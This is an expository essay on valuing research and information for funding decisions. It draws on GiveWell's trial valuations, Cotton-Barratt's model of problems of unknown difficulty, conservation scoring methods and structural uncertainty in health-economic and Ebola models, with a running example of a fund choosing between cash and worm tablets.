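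Other papers examine how general the problem is. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the signal alone that makes the first small amount of information worthless, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) gives conditions under which the value of information rises at an increasing rate throughout, not only near zero.

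Measuring information by the number of observations doesn't reliably avoid increasing returns either. Chade and Schlee cite several models in which each extra observation adds less value than the last, but they also construct one in which each adds more. They acknowledge that their conditions are strong, but conclude that increasing returns are difficult to rule out in any fairly general model, so a funder can't assume that half the budget will produce at least half the value.

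### Measuring what seems unmeasurable

The management consultant Douglas Hubbard argues in *How to Measure Anything* that people give up on measurement too soon. He counts any observation that reduces uncertainty as a measurement, so something that nobody can measure exactly may still be measurable in part. Under his Rule of Five, if the fund tested five randomly chosen children for worms, there would be a 93.75% chance that the region's median egg count lay between the lowest and highest results. The median falls outside that range only if all five children are above it or all five are below it, and each of these outcomes has a 1 in 32 chance.

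Hubbard also claims that the quantities organisations neglect are often the ones most worth measuring, a pattern he calls measurement inversion. His evidence comes from his own consulting work, in which he spends a couple of days training a client's managers to give probabilities that match how often they turn out to be right. He then uses those probabilities to calculate the value of information for each important unknown in the decision. He finds that the highest values are often for things the managers had never considered measuring because they didn't know how.

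This is weaker evidence than it may appear. Managers who hire a consultant usually have a hard decision to make, so their cases may not be typical. The same pattern could also arise in a firm that had measured sensibly all along. Once a firm has studied a cost closely, it has little left to learn about it, so further measurement has a low value even if the earlier effort was worthwhile. Managers will give a wide range for anything nobody has studied, and a wide range tends to produce a high value, as it did for fire in New South Wales. A high value shows that an answer would be useful, but it doesn't show that any study could provide one.

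Hubbard's claim that partial measurement is usually possible has better support, including from GiveWell's work on the weights it gives to lives and incomes. In slides titled *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown, a GiveWell programme officer, describes how one of these weights changed after a survey asked people in the kind of communities GiveWell's programmes serve about their own preferences. In 2019, GiveWell valued preventing the death of a child under five 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The survey put the figure at 143 by one method and 318 by another. GiveWell raised its weight to 100 in 2020.

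The survey didn't settle the question. Its two methods gave results that differed by more than a factor of two, and GiveWell chose a weight below both. But that weight was still double the previous one, which is enough to change how a programme that saves young children ranks against one that raises incomes.

The Malawi trial will also partly test GiveWell's usual assumption that a drug which halves malaria infections also halves malaria deaths. GiveWell relies on this assumption because deaths are too rare for most trials to detect a difference. It would be wrong if the infections the drug failed to prevent were the dangerous ones. The trial will compare the fall in infections with the fall in hospital admissions for malaria, which are common enough to count and more closely related to deaths than infections are.

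For the fund, though, testing even five thousand children would show only how heavily infected the region is, not whether a light infection does any harm.

### Late results and slow uptake

Suppose the fund will make a grant of the same size at the end of each of the next fifteen years and then close. A complete answer available today would improve every grant by an expected 9 units, for a total of about 100 units at an annual discount rate of 4%. If the answer arrives just after the tenth grant, it can improve only the last five and is worth about 27. A result with an accuracy of 0.8 arriving then is worth about 13. If better alternatives appear in the meantime, they would shorten the useful period further.

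Holding back funding until the result is in also has a drawback. GiveWell expects the first results from Malawi in mid to late 2027, and grants based on them might reach children in 2028 or 2029. It already pays for preventive drugs in parts of Uganda and Mozambique but has been cautious about expanding there. Macke described the choice as a hard trade-off. The drugs probably save lives now, but using a combination in which only one drug works could speed up resistance to a medicine that many countries keep in reserve for treatment.

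A published result helps other people only if they act on it. Heath notes that standard calculations assume everyone follows the new recommendation immediately, whereas medical practice often changes slowly and incompletely. To correct for this, let *m* be the share of patients who now receive each option and *m*(*X*) the share who would receive it after the data. The adjusted value is

E over *X* of [Σ over *d* of *m*(*X*) × E(*U*(*d*, *θ*) given *X*)] − Σ over *d* of *m* × E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

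In Heath's method, the share that an option gains depends on the probability, after the study, that the option is best. This dependence matters a great deal when the evidence is weak. Suppose other funds face the same choice about tablets but won't abandon cash until the probability of model 1 reaches 0.7, although they would gain by switching at 0.4. A study needs an accuracy of about 0.85 to make them switch. A study with an accuracy of 0.8 is worth 4.4 units to a fund that follows it, but nothing to these cautious funds.

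The correction can also raise the value. Suppose 40% of the money now goes to tablets, even though cash has the higher expected payoff. The average payoff is then 8 units instead of 10. If everyone chose correctly after a complete answer, the average would rise to 19, a gain of 11 rather than the 9 in the original calculation. But a funder shouldn't credit the research with all 11, because moving the tablet money to cash on the existing evidence would have gained 2 of them.

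### How GiveWell values a trial

Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) report in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* that GiveWell directs about $10 million a year to new randomised trials. That money could have paid for programmes, so GiveWell estimates how much good each trial would do per dollar by improving later grants. It expresses this estimate as a multiple of the good the same money would do as cash for poor households, and uses it as one input to its decision.

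In Brown's worked example, a study costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a positive result. If the result is positive, GiveWell will move $10 million a year for ten years into the programme. The programme would then be 11 times as good as cash, while the money would otherwise go to something 10 times as good. The study could therefore influence $100 million, but each dollar would gain only the difference between 10 and 11 times cash.

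Multiplying $100 million by that difference and by 30% gives a benefit equal to $30 million in cash, or 15 times the cost of the study. Discounting for the ten years over which the benefit arrives reduces this to 12 times the cost. Since the alternative use of the $2 million is 10 times as good as cash, the study is worth funding, but not by much. The alternative would be better if the chance of a positive result were under about 25%.

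Delay would have the same effect. The discounting in the example is consistent with a rate of 4% a year and with money starting to move within about a year. If the results took five years longer, the study would be only about 10 times as good as cash, the same as the alternative. If they took ten years longer, it would be about 8 times as good. These figures hold the later benefits fixed, so they don't include the chance that the decision will have disappeared by then.

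GiveWell planned to contribute $3.8 million of the $4.8 million cost of a trial of eyeglasses. It had already estimated that giving out glasses was 11 to 15 times as good as giving cash, but was very unsure how much glasses raise the consumption of people whose work doesn't depend heavily on their eyesight. It did its calculation for the trial at three levels of its funding bar, the multiple of cash that a programme must exceed to receive money.

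At the middle bar of 10 times cash, GiveWell thought it was 70% likely to fund glasses even without a trial. It estimated a 5% chance that the trial would fail, for instance because of a pandemic or because too many participants dropped out. It then estimated a 20% chance that the trial would lead GiveWell to put more money into glasses, a 20% chance that it would lead to less, and a 60% chance of no change.

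About 70% of the trial's estimated value came from the possibility of spending less on glasses. Without a trial, GiveWell expected to spend about $24 million a year on them, so a bad result would free a large sum, while a good result would add only about $10 million a year. For the fund, all the value came from the possibility of a good result for the tablets, because the fund already planned to give cash. As GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* points out, a disappointing result is useful when it leads funders to move money somewhere better.

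GiveWell initially estimated that the trial was 14 times as good as cash. It then subtracted 20% for the risk that a misleading result would cause a wrong decision and 10% for the chance that someone else would have paid for the trial. It added 20% for the benefit to other funders and researchers, for a final figure of 13.

The 20% deduction for misleading results is an assumption, and a flat deduction may overstate the value of a weak study. In the fund's example, a loss of 20% of the full value corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.92. At an accuracy of 0.8, just over half the value is lost, and below 0.61, all of it is.

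Some trials have greatly changed GiveWell's spending. It paid $4 million for a trial of New Incentives, a programme that gives cash to caregivers in northern Nigeria when they have children vaccinated. According to Brown, the trial covered 167 clinics and found an effect on full vaccination 1.7 times as large as GiveWell's previous best guess. More than $100 million in further grants followed. As in the worked example, the benefit of the trial is the extra good that this money did compared with its next best use.

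A much cheaper trial had the opposite result. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a study of No Lean Season, which encouraged people to migrate for work during the hungry months. Earlier trials had found that the programme raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. The new one found no effect in 2017 and a rise of 12 points in 2018. These findings roughly halved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness, and GiveWell didn't direct $5 million a year to it, as it probably would have otherwise.

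GiveWell now spends more on research of this kind. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* (2026), it made 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, specifically to improve later funding decisions. Not all of them paid for trials. The episode also describes a household survey in six Indian cities that measured how much iron-fortified flour people ate and which household members ate it. The survey resolved some of GiveWell's uncertainty about the programme, and GiveWell used the results in deciding to renew the programme's funding.

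Brown and colleagues chose their examples to show that research can redirect large sums, so they aren't evidence of how often it does. GiveWell forecast a 54% to 70% chance, depending on the funding bar, that the eyeglasses trial would change nothing.

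## How likely research is to succeed

Because researchers have run many similar trials, GiveWell could estimate that its eyeglasses trial had a 5% chance of failing. No comparable record exists for research into whether a light worm infection harms a child. Yet the third premise, that the chance of success justifies the cost, requires the fund to estimate that chance, even if it doesn't know whether finding the answer would cost a million dollars or a billion.

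In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way of estimating how likely research is to succeed. His model is for problems that only need to be solved once and don't closely resemble problems already solved, such as designing an economical fusion reactor or proving Goldbach's conjecture. It isn't meant for tasks like proofreading, where anyone who has done a few pages can estimate quite well how long a 100,000-word book will take.

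### The model of unknown difficulty

In the model, every problem has a difficulty *D*, the total effort needed to solve it. Effort below *D* achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D* in advance, and people may be unsure of even its order of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulties has more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

He approximates such beliefs by spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from a lowest plausible difficulty *x* to a highest *y*. This makes *D* as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. The chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is then the share of the scale that *z* has covered:

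P(success by *z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Doubling *z* always adds ln 2 to the numerator, so each doubling of effort raises the chance of success by the same amount. This pattern is called logarithmic returns. But each doubling costs twice as much as the last, so the amount an extra dollar adds to the chance of success is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

If people have spent *z* without success, *D* must be greater than *z*, so the chance that raising the total from *z* to *z*′ will succeed becomes ln(*z*′/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*).

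Suppose that researchers have spent $1 million on the worm question without finding an answer, and that finding one might cost any amount up to $1 billion. The chance that doubling the total to $2 million will produce an answer is then ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%. (Each tenfold range has a one in three chance of containing *D*, slightly more than Cotton-Barratt's 30%.) The upper limit is a guess, but raising it a thousandfold, to $1 trillion, would only halve the chance to 5%.

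Cotton-Barratt also discusses a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. With this distribution, the next doubling has the same chance of success no matter how many have failed. That chance depends on a shape parameter, which he thinks is harder to estimate by introspection than an upper limit.

### When there may be no answer

The calculation so far assumes that enough effort would solve the problem. For problems that might be impossible, Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. If the fund thinks there is a 50% chance that no feasible effort would be enough, the 10% falls to 5%. A full answer is worth 9 units to the fund, so the next $1 million of research is worth about 0.45 units. The fund should pay for it only if the same money would do less good elsewhere.

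Failure would give the fund some evidence that the problem is unsolvable. Before the fund spends the second million, there is a 50% chance that no feasible effort would solve the problem, a 45% chance that solving it would take more than $2 million, and a 5% chance that the second million will solve it. Failure rules out the last possibility, so the probability that the problem is unsolvable rises to 0.50/0.95, or about 53%.

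| Total spent without success | Probability that no feasible effort suffices | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Value of the next doubling | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 5.0% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $2 million | 53% | 5.3% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| $8 million | 59% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| $32 million | 67% | 6.7% | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| $128 million | 77% | 7.7% | 0.70 | 0.005 |

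With each failure, the fund becomes more pessimistic about ever getting an answer, but the next doubling is slightly more likely to succeed than the last. This is because failure rules out the lower difficulties, which leaves less of the range to search if the problem is solvable at all. After $128 million, however, the next doubling costs 128 times as much as the first and is worth only about one and a half times as much. The fund can pay for one doubling at a time and stop when the next is worth less than the alternative.

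### Other people's effort

The range of possible costs matters even when the best guess is good. Suppose other funders will spend $20 million on a problem, a foundation could add another $20 million, and the best guess is that a solution will cost $30 million. If that guess were exactly right, the foundation's money would be certain to make the difference. But if the cost could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, the chance that it lies between $20 million and $40 million is only 10%.

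The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) argued that this mistake leads people to overrate their chance of being decisive on large problems. Cotton-Barratt replied that the mistake can also lead people to underrate that chance. If its best guess were $100 million, the foundation would conclude that its money was useless, although it would still have a 10% chance of making the difference.

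He added that somebody will often solve the problem eventually anyway, so that extra work only brings the solution forward. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt estimated what this is worth. If the world spends *R* a year on a problem, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by about 1/*R* of a year. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of having the solution, *z* the total spent so far, and *p* the probability of success by the time the total reaches *y*. If spending grows steadily and the benefit grows with the economy, the dollar is worth roughly

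*B* × *p* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

Cotton-Barratt tried this on nuclear fusion with round numbers. He assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold. On these assumptions, an extra dollar brings an expected benefit of $22. He took this as a reason to do a more careful calculation with better numbers.

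The same essay gives a rule for a problem with only one funder, comparing research now with investing the money and doing the research a year later. If the interest rate is 3% and, as in the worm example, there is an even chance of success within a thousandfold increase in effort, research now is better until total spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit of an answer. A funder that had already spent $1 million should continue this year if an answer would be worth more than about $500,000 a year. The rule assumes that the research is worth doing at some point, and only determines when.

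Bringing an answer forward from fifty years away to forty is no help to a fund that will close in fifteen.

### When success and value go together

Multiplying the chance of success by the value of an answer assumes that the two are independent, and they may not be. finm imagines someone tossing a coin to choose between two puzzles. One pays $1,000 and is almost impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half. Multiplying these gives about $250, but the expected winnings are less than a dollar.

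Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of showing the fund which worm model is right. If it is equally likely to succeed under either model, it is worth 0.9 units. If it can succeed only when model 1 is true, every success leads the fund to switch to tablets, for a gain of 30 units, so the project is worth 3 units.

If the project can succeed only when model 2 is true, it is worth nothing. Success would confirm the fund's plan to give cash, and failure would raise the probability of model 1 only to 0.33, below the 0.4 the fund needs to switch. The fund should therefore ask how likely the project is to succeed in the cases where its answer would change the grant.

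### Where the model fits badly

Some research needs a known minimum of money or effort before it can succeed. A trial has to recruit enough children before it can show anything, so its first million dollars may achieve nothing on their own. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with one part that predictably takes 1,000 units of effort and another of unknown difficulty. The whole task must take more than 1,000 units, and may well take only slightly more. Doubling the money for a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because nobody could have distributed a vaccine to billions of people for that sum.

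A known but slow method has the opposite effect. If it takes 100,000 units of effort, and nobody knows whether there is a quicker one, much of the probability for the effort required falls at 100,000. The worm question may be like this. If a $20 million trial in the region would almost certainly settle it, the difficulty is largely known, and the fund should value that trial as it would any other.

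Other problems, such as sending people to other stars, may be solvable but far out of reach. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this with a separate factor for whether current effort has reached the range where success is plausible. When it hasn't, more work can be worth almost nothing.

The model also ignores partial progress. If the fund surveys children to estimate what share swallow their tablets, it has no threshold to reach, because each child surveyed makes the estimate a little more precise. finm acknowledges that few real problems are entirely all-or-nothing. The threshold model suits the worm question only if the fund would learn nothing from a half-finished investigation.

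Cotton-Barratt argues from examples and theory that logarithmic returns are often a reasonable first approximation for whole fields of research. This could happen, for example, if a field contains many questions whose difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, because the number answered would then grow roughly with the logarithm of effort. That claim is about what the field will produce, whereas the logarithm for a single question describes only what someone who doesn't know its difficulty should expect.

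### How much tractability varies

People who compare problems often define tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve. In 2022, Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue more generally that tractability seldom differs by more than a factor of 100 between the problems people seriously consider, so a problem 300 times as large as another is unlikely to lose its whole advantage by being harder.

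Kwa started from a baseline of a 10% chance of solving a problem with each doubling of the effort spent on it. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and few important problems are that easy. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, would still give only a 10% chance. Kwa thought that most problems that can be solved in theory are more tractable than this, and that a thousandfold increase in effort would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of proving even the Riemann hypothesis.

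The threshold model partly supports him. Not knowing the difficulty would by itself lower the chance of success to 1% per doubling of spending only if the possible difficulties ranged over 100 doublings, up to about 10³⁰ times what people have already spent, which is far beyond any realistic budget.

But Kwa made exceptions for problems that may be unsolvable in theory, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or where returns are far from logarithmic. As an example of the second, he quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. A reader suggested another case, a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and used up every method they know. The student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours could well be under 1%.

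Uncertainties that seem impractical to resolve are especially likely to fall under these exceptions. For the fund, a guess at the maximum cost matters less than whether anyone can describe a study that would distinguish the two worm models. If nobody can, the 10% baseline is irrelevant to its decision.

A problem with a low chance of success per dollar can still deserve a lot of money in total. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about how hard it is to prevent a particular risk. The first thinks each extra worker is ten times as useful as the second does. But the second would probably invest about 10,000 times as much overall, because the first expects useful work to run out after about a hundred people.

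### Scoring questions without a full model

These calculations need a payoff for every option under every model. Early in conservation planning, managers may lack the resources to work out these payoffs (*Qualitative value of information provides a transparent and repeatable method*, 2023). Some score their uncertainties instead.

In January 2020 species experts and land managers met for two and a half days in Titusville, Florida, to plan experiments on habitat for the eastern black rail, a small, secretive marsh bird. The US Geological Survey published their scores as USGS's *Elicited qualitative value of information scores for eastern black rail uncertainties* (2023). Twenty-six participants scored hypotheses on three scales, which the dataset defines as follows:

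- *Magnitude* runs from 0 to 4 and reflects how much theory and evidence support the hypothesis.
- *Relevance* runs from 0 to 3 and measures how likely the preferred action is to change if the uncertainty were resolved.
- *Reducibility* runs from 0 to 3 and measures how far research and monitoring could resolve it.

*Decision-relevant Uncertainty* (Runge, 2020) explains the reasoning behind these scales. The magnitude score is zero when managers are sure that a hypothesis is true or that it is false, and reaches 4 in between. Managers should judge reducibility separately, by considering what data already exist, what a study would cost, and whether it could detect the effect. The last requires a power analysis, which calculates how large a study must be to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Weinberg's estimate of 8 billion mice was a calculation of this kind.

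Runge, Rushing and colleagues (2023) made the scoring more rigorous in *A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales*. They split the formula for the value of perfect information into a magnitude part and a relevance part, which the analyst scores and multiplies. The fund's 9 units split similarly into a 0.3 probability that cash is the wrong choice and the 30 units that switching would gain. The new scales are ratio scales, on which a score of 4 represents twice as much as a score of 2, and without that property the product would have no clear meaning.

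The value of perfect information assumes that the uncertainty disappears, so reducibility isn't one of the two parts. *Using constructed value of information to evaluate research needs* (2025), a study of conservation in the Chesapeake Bay watershed, added a measure of reducibility when it ranked seven assumptions about how farmers and their advisers behave.

The following scores for the fund are invented, and multiplying all three is only one way to combine them.

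| Question | Magnitude | Relevance | Reducibility | Magnitude × relevance | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a light worm infection do harm? | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| How long do the benefits of cash last? | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| How many of the tablets do children swallow? | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| What will tablets cost next year? | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Without reducibility, the worm question comes first and the question about swallowing tablets comes third. With reducibility, they change places.

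Even this ranking puts the worm question too high. Its score of 1 out of 3 treats it as one third as reducible as the question about swallowing tablets, which a survey could settle. Suppose the real chances of an answer are 5% for worms, 50% for the benefits of cash, and 90% for both swallowing and the price. Multiplying magnitude and relevance by these chances gives 0.6 for worms, 4 for cash, 5.4 for swallowing and 0.9 for the price. The worm question now ranks last, below even the price, which hardly matters to the decision. A fund that uses scores should therefore replace the reducibility score with a rough probability wherever it can, and compare the costs of the studies separately.

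Some methods rank uncertainties without considering whether resolving them would change a decision. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* recommends ranking uncertainties by how much each contributes to the assessment's overall uncertainty, including when the aim is to identify areas for further research. A fund that followed this advice could rank the worm question first even if cash were certain to be the better choice.

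### Whether to "at least try"

In 2020 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, debated whether difficulty is a reason not to start a line of research. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a post on the movement's online forum, complained that almost nobody was comparing broad causes such as global health and animal welfare. It summarised Paul Christiano's earlier argument that such research would make progress, because people had done very little of it and humanity has a good record of eventually making headway on difficult subjects. The summary added, "Even if difficult, we should at least try!" It said that researchers would learn why the work was hard, and should continue until returns diminished.

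A doctoral student replied that so little of this research existed because it is extremely difficult, not because nobody had thought of it. The student also argued that the appeal to history suffers from survivorship bias, since it leaves out the subjects that people gave up on. In the student's view, trying is worthwhile only if the expected returns are better than those of the next alternative, and they might already be too low. The student was especially doubtful about research on how to influence the far future.

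The post's author, drawing on experience in government, replied that about two thirds of policy development is very easy because it consists of finding solutions that already exist elsewhere. Fields such as enterprise risk management had useful methods that the movement rarely considered. The student agreed that adopting established practice offered easy gains, but distinguished this from research and warned that putting the practice into effect can itself be very hard.

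The student was right about the rule for when to stop. With logarithmic returns, each dollar buys less than the one before it from the start, so "until diminishing returns" gives no stopping point. Researchers may also learn little from a failed attempt. In the worm example, spending a million dollars without success raises the probability that the problem is unsolvable only from 50% to 53%. To learn why a question is hard, researchers need attempts that show where they got stuck.

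The post and its comments contain evidence both for and against the idea that the field was neglected because it was hard. GiveWell planned in 2018 and 2019 to widen its research but failed to, which it blamed mainly on a shortage of staff. That is a reason to think the easier questions were still open. But a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford commented that people who start listing and ranking causes typically conclude that this isn't the most helpful approach, and that building a simple model of the world is often better. If so, people had made more attempts than the published work showed, and the small amount of published work was weaker evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

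## When the doubt is about which model is right

A simple model can show which unknowns matter only among those it includes. Suppose the fund's analyst uses only the proportional model of worm damage and finds that tablets beat cash by 30 units, while a colleague uses only the threshold model and finds cash ahead by 20. Neither calculation includes any doubt about how worms do harm, so both analysts would value a worm study at zero. When the fund includes both models in one calculation, learning which is right is worth 9 units.

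This makes the first premise harder to judge for a model than for a parameter. An analyst can check whether another parameter value would change the decision by changing one number and running the model again, but to check another model, someone has to think of it and build it. Another model can change the decision. *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling* cites work on breast cancer and on chickenpox vaccination in which a different model structure led to a different recommendation.

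The second premise is harder too. Studying four times as many children usually halves the error in the estimate of a parameter. But how much a study helps to choose between two models depends on how differently they predict its result. The fund will switch to tablets only after a result that is more than about 1.6 times as probable under the proportional model as under the threshold model. A larger version of the old trial couldn't produce such a result, because both models predict what the old trial found.

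Health economists often have only this kind of data. Their trials follow patients for a few years, but their models have to forecast costs and health over a lifetime. According to *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, models that are all plausible in the short term may give widely different lifetime results. Analysts usually respond by showing the results under different assumptions, without saying how plausible each one is.

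### Priorities set by a trial

A calculation inside one model can also lead researchers to study the wrong parameter. The Dutch health system may pay for an expensive medicine on condition that someone collects data on its actual use and cost-effectiveness within four years. Corro Ramos, Rutten-van Mölken and Al (2015), in *Determining the impact of modeling additional sources of uncertainty in value-of-information analysis*, asked which uncertainties are usually missing from the initial model but might become relevant by the end of those four years. They added these to a model typical of chronic progressive diseases, with four health states, and recalculated the value of information.

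The main differences came from compliance, or whether patients take the drug as prescribed, which matters less in a trial than in ordinary life. If a model treats compliance as certain, the calculated value of research on it is zero, however much patients differ. Corro Ramos and colleagues concluded that modelling only the trial data, as is usual, can lead to wrong decisions, and that analysts should include the later uncertainties from the start. The fund would make the same mistake if its model assumed that every child swallows the tablets.

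Coyle and Coyle (2025) note in *The Impact of Alternative Specifications of Uncertainty Relating to Extrapolation* that value-of-information analyses frequently recommend repeating short-term trials. This recommendation may sometimes be right, but we would also expect it if analysts treat the trial results as uncertain and assume a fixed long-term forecast.

### Averaging over rival models

One remedy is to list the rival models and treat which one is true as another unknown, as the fund did when it gave its two models probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. If the models also have uncertain parameters, the analyst first averages each model's payoffs over them. The value of learning which model is true is then a value of partial perfect information.

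Data can revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(model *i* given data) = P(data given model *i*) × P(model *i*) / Σ over *j* of [P(data given model *j*) × P(model *j*)]

The rule needs data on something the models predict differently. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott point out in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (2012) that nobody measures the full costs and health effects of competing policies over long periods. If researchers have only two years of results for a drug and want to predict ten, the data can help them weigh some of the choices inside a model but leave others untested. They have to weigh the untested choices by judgement, and it's hard to say how probable an abstract model is.

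The rule also assumes that one of the listed models is true. If so, its probability will approach 1 as informative data accumulate. If none is true, the probability will tend to concentrate on whichever listed model fits best. The fund could then become almost certain of a false model, and the calculation would assign no value to further research.

Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, prefer to weight models by how well they predict, because they consider this more suitable for complex processes such as disease progression. They applied model averaging to a comparison of two operations for repairing an abdominal aortic aneurysm. Predictive weights are a sensible way to combine forecasts when every model is false. But a weight of 0.3 does not mean the model has a 30% chance of being true, so it is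 unclear what "the value of learning which model is true" would mean with these weights.

Suppose the fund sets aside 10% probability for a model it hasn't listed and scales the other two down to 27% and 63%. Cash still pays 10 units. If tablets would pay 40 units under the missing model, the value of learning which model is true rises from 9 to 11.1. If they would lose 10, it falls to 8.1. If they would pay 70, tablets become the better choice today. The fund can try a range of payoffs, but it can't calculate the right one because nobody has described the missing model.

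### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, coded 37 of the models published for the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa and ran them with the same five interventions. The ranking of the interventions was fairly consistent, even though the forecasts of cases varied enormously. Reducing transmission at funerals and reducing it in the community were generally the best two. Critics had taken the wide spread of forecasts published during the outbreak as a sign that the models were of little use.

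They then calculated the value of information, measured in cases avoided. Resolving all the uncertainty specific to the models would have cut the caseload by 11%. Learning the model structure would have provided 82% of that reduction, or about 9% of all cases, and learning how large the outbreak would be only 12%, or a little more than 1% of all cases.

The forecasts could differ widely without changing which intervention is best. Suppose one model predicts 10,000 cases and another predicts a million, but in both, safer burials prevent 30% of cases and extra hospital beds prevent 20%. Safer burials are the better choice under either forecast, so someone choosing between burials and beds gains nothing by learning which forecast is right.

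Now suppose both models predict 100,000 cases. In the first, many infections happen at funerals, so burials would prevent 30% of cases and beds 20%. In the second, few infections happen there, so burials would prevent 10% and beds 25%. If the two models are equally likely, beds are the better choice now, preventing 22.5% of cases on average. Someone who knew which model was right would choose burials under the first and beds under the second, preventing 27.5% on average. Knowing the right model would therefore prevent an average of 5,000 more cases, even though both models predict an outbreak of the same size.

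The result depends on the decision being made. A government that has already chosen an intervention and must decide how many beds to build or how much money to ask for would care a great deal about the caseload. The calculation also covers only published models, and modellers who share data and training may share mistakes. If analysts give every published model the same weight, a structure that ten teams copied counts ten times.

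How well an intervention will work in practice is also uncertain. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, another paper on Ebola, argues for considering this uncertainty together with uncertainty about the disease. With an entirely new pathogen, researchers must learn something about how it spreads before they can identify useful interventions. When a familiar disease appears in a new place, the most important unknown may be how well interventions work there.

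### Putting the errors inside one model

Epidemiologists had 37 models to compare. Health economists typically have one, and no observations of its final output. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, therefore ask how wrong that one model might be, and what it would be worth to find out. They call the gap between what part of a model gives and the true value a discrepancy. The method has five steps:

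1. Split the model into small parts whose results someone could in principle observe, such as the share of people who develop diabetes.
2. Ask of each part whether it would give the true result if all the numbers fed into it were true. Where the answer is no, add an error term.
3. Judge how large each error could be, and in which direction, and express this as a probability distribution. These judgements will be crude, so the ranges should be wide.
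4. Run the model many times with random values for the inputs and the errors, and check that the spread of results is plausible.
5. Calculate the value of learning the errors, as for any other unknown.

Strong and Oakley treat the last figure as a rough upper limit on the value of improving the model. A better model will usually need new inputs, which will also be uncertain.

In their earlier paper, Strong and colleagues tried the first four steps on a simplified model of a scheme in which doctors prescribe exercise. The model estimated that the scheme was worth £247 per person after costs, with a 95% range from a loss of £315 to a gain of £1,002. It included only heart disease, stroke and diabetes, and assumed that these occur independently and that a fixed share of people who start exercising keep it up.

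They added 48 error terms, most of them with a standard deviation of about 5% of the quantity concerned. The average stayed at £247, but the range widened to between −£886 and £1,444, and the probability that the scheme was worth its cost fell from 0.77 to 0.66. The errors that contributed most were all in the part of the model that calculated how many people would have each combination of diseases. This remained true when they halved or doubled the assumed errors in various combinations.

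They rebuilt that part so that people gradually gave up exercising. The estimated gain fell to £71 per person and the probability to 0.59. They had used the error terms to find the part to rebuild, but had given every error an average of zero, so the terms didn't indicate that the estimate was too high. The average gain remained positive, so a decision-maker who went by it would still have recommended the scheme.

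An error can make a forecast much less certain without affecting the choice. Strong's doctoral thesis, *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models* (2012), therefore calculates the value of learning the errors in a second case, an old model that compares one HIV drug with a combination of two. Each year, the model moves patients between four states: two earlier stages of infection, AIDS, and death. The thesis considers three assumptions that might be wrong.

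| Assumption in doubt | Value of learning the errors, per patient | Value of learning everything, per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death from each stage stays constant over time | £7.86 | £401.53 |
| The combination stays fully effective for 20 years | £110.21 | £333.43 |
| Only a patient's present stage affects what happens next | £699.06 | £957.28 |

For 1,000 patients, an analyst could justify spending at most about £8,000 on correcting the first assumption, but up to about £700,000 on the third. Strong concludes that the simple model is good enough if only the first assumption is in doubt. These figures are based on valuing a year of life at £12,000, which he chose to make the decision close. At £30,000 a year, the combination was so clearly worth its cost that learning more had almost no value.

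Without any error terms, the value of learning everything was £365.42. Doubt about the second assumption lowered that figure, probably because it made the choice less close. In the original model, the combination was ahead of the single drug by a little under £1,000 per patient. Once Strong allowed for the drugs losing their effect, the combination was behind by about £1,300. Thinking about how the model might be wrong changed the decision before anyone did any research.

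The large value in the third row comes partly from what he assumed about the errors. For the first assumption, he supposed that an error for one treatment would almost always come with a similar error for the other, so much of the error cancels when the two are compared, as the size of the outbreak did for Ebola. For the third, he allowed a wide range of errors and let those for the two treatments vary independently, though nobody had measured either pattern.

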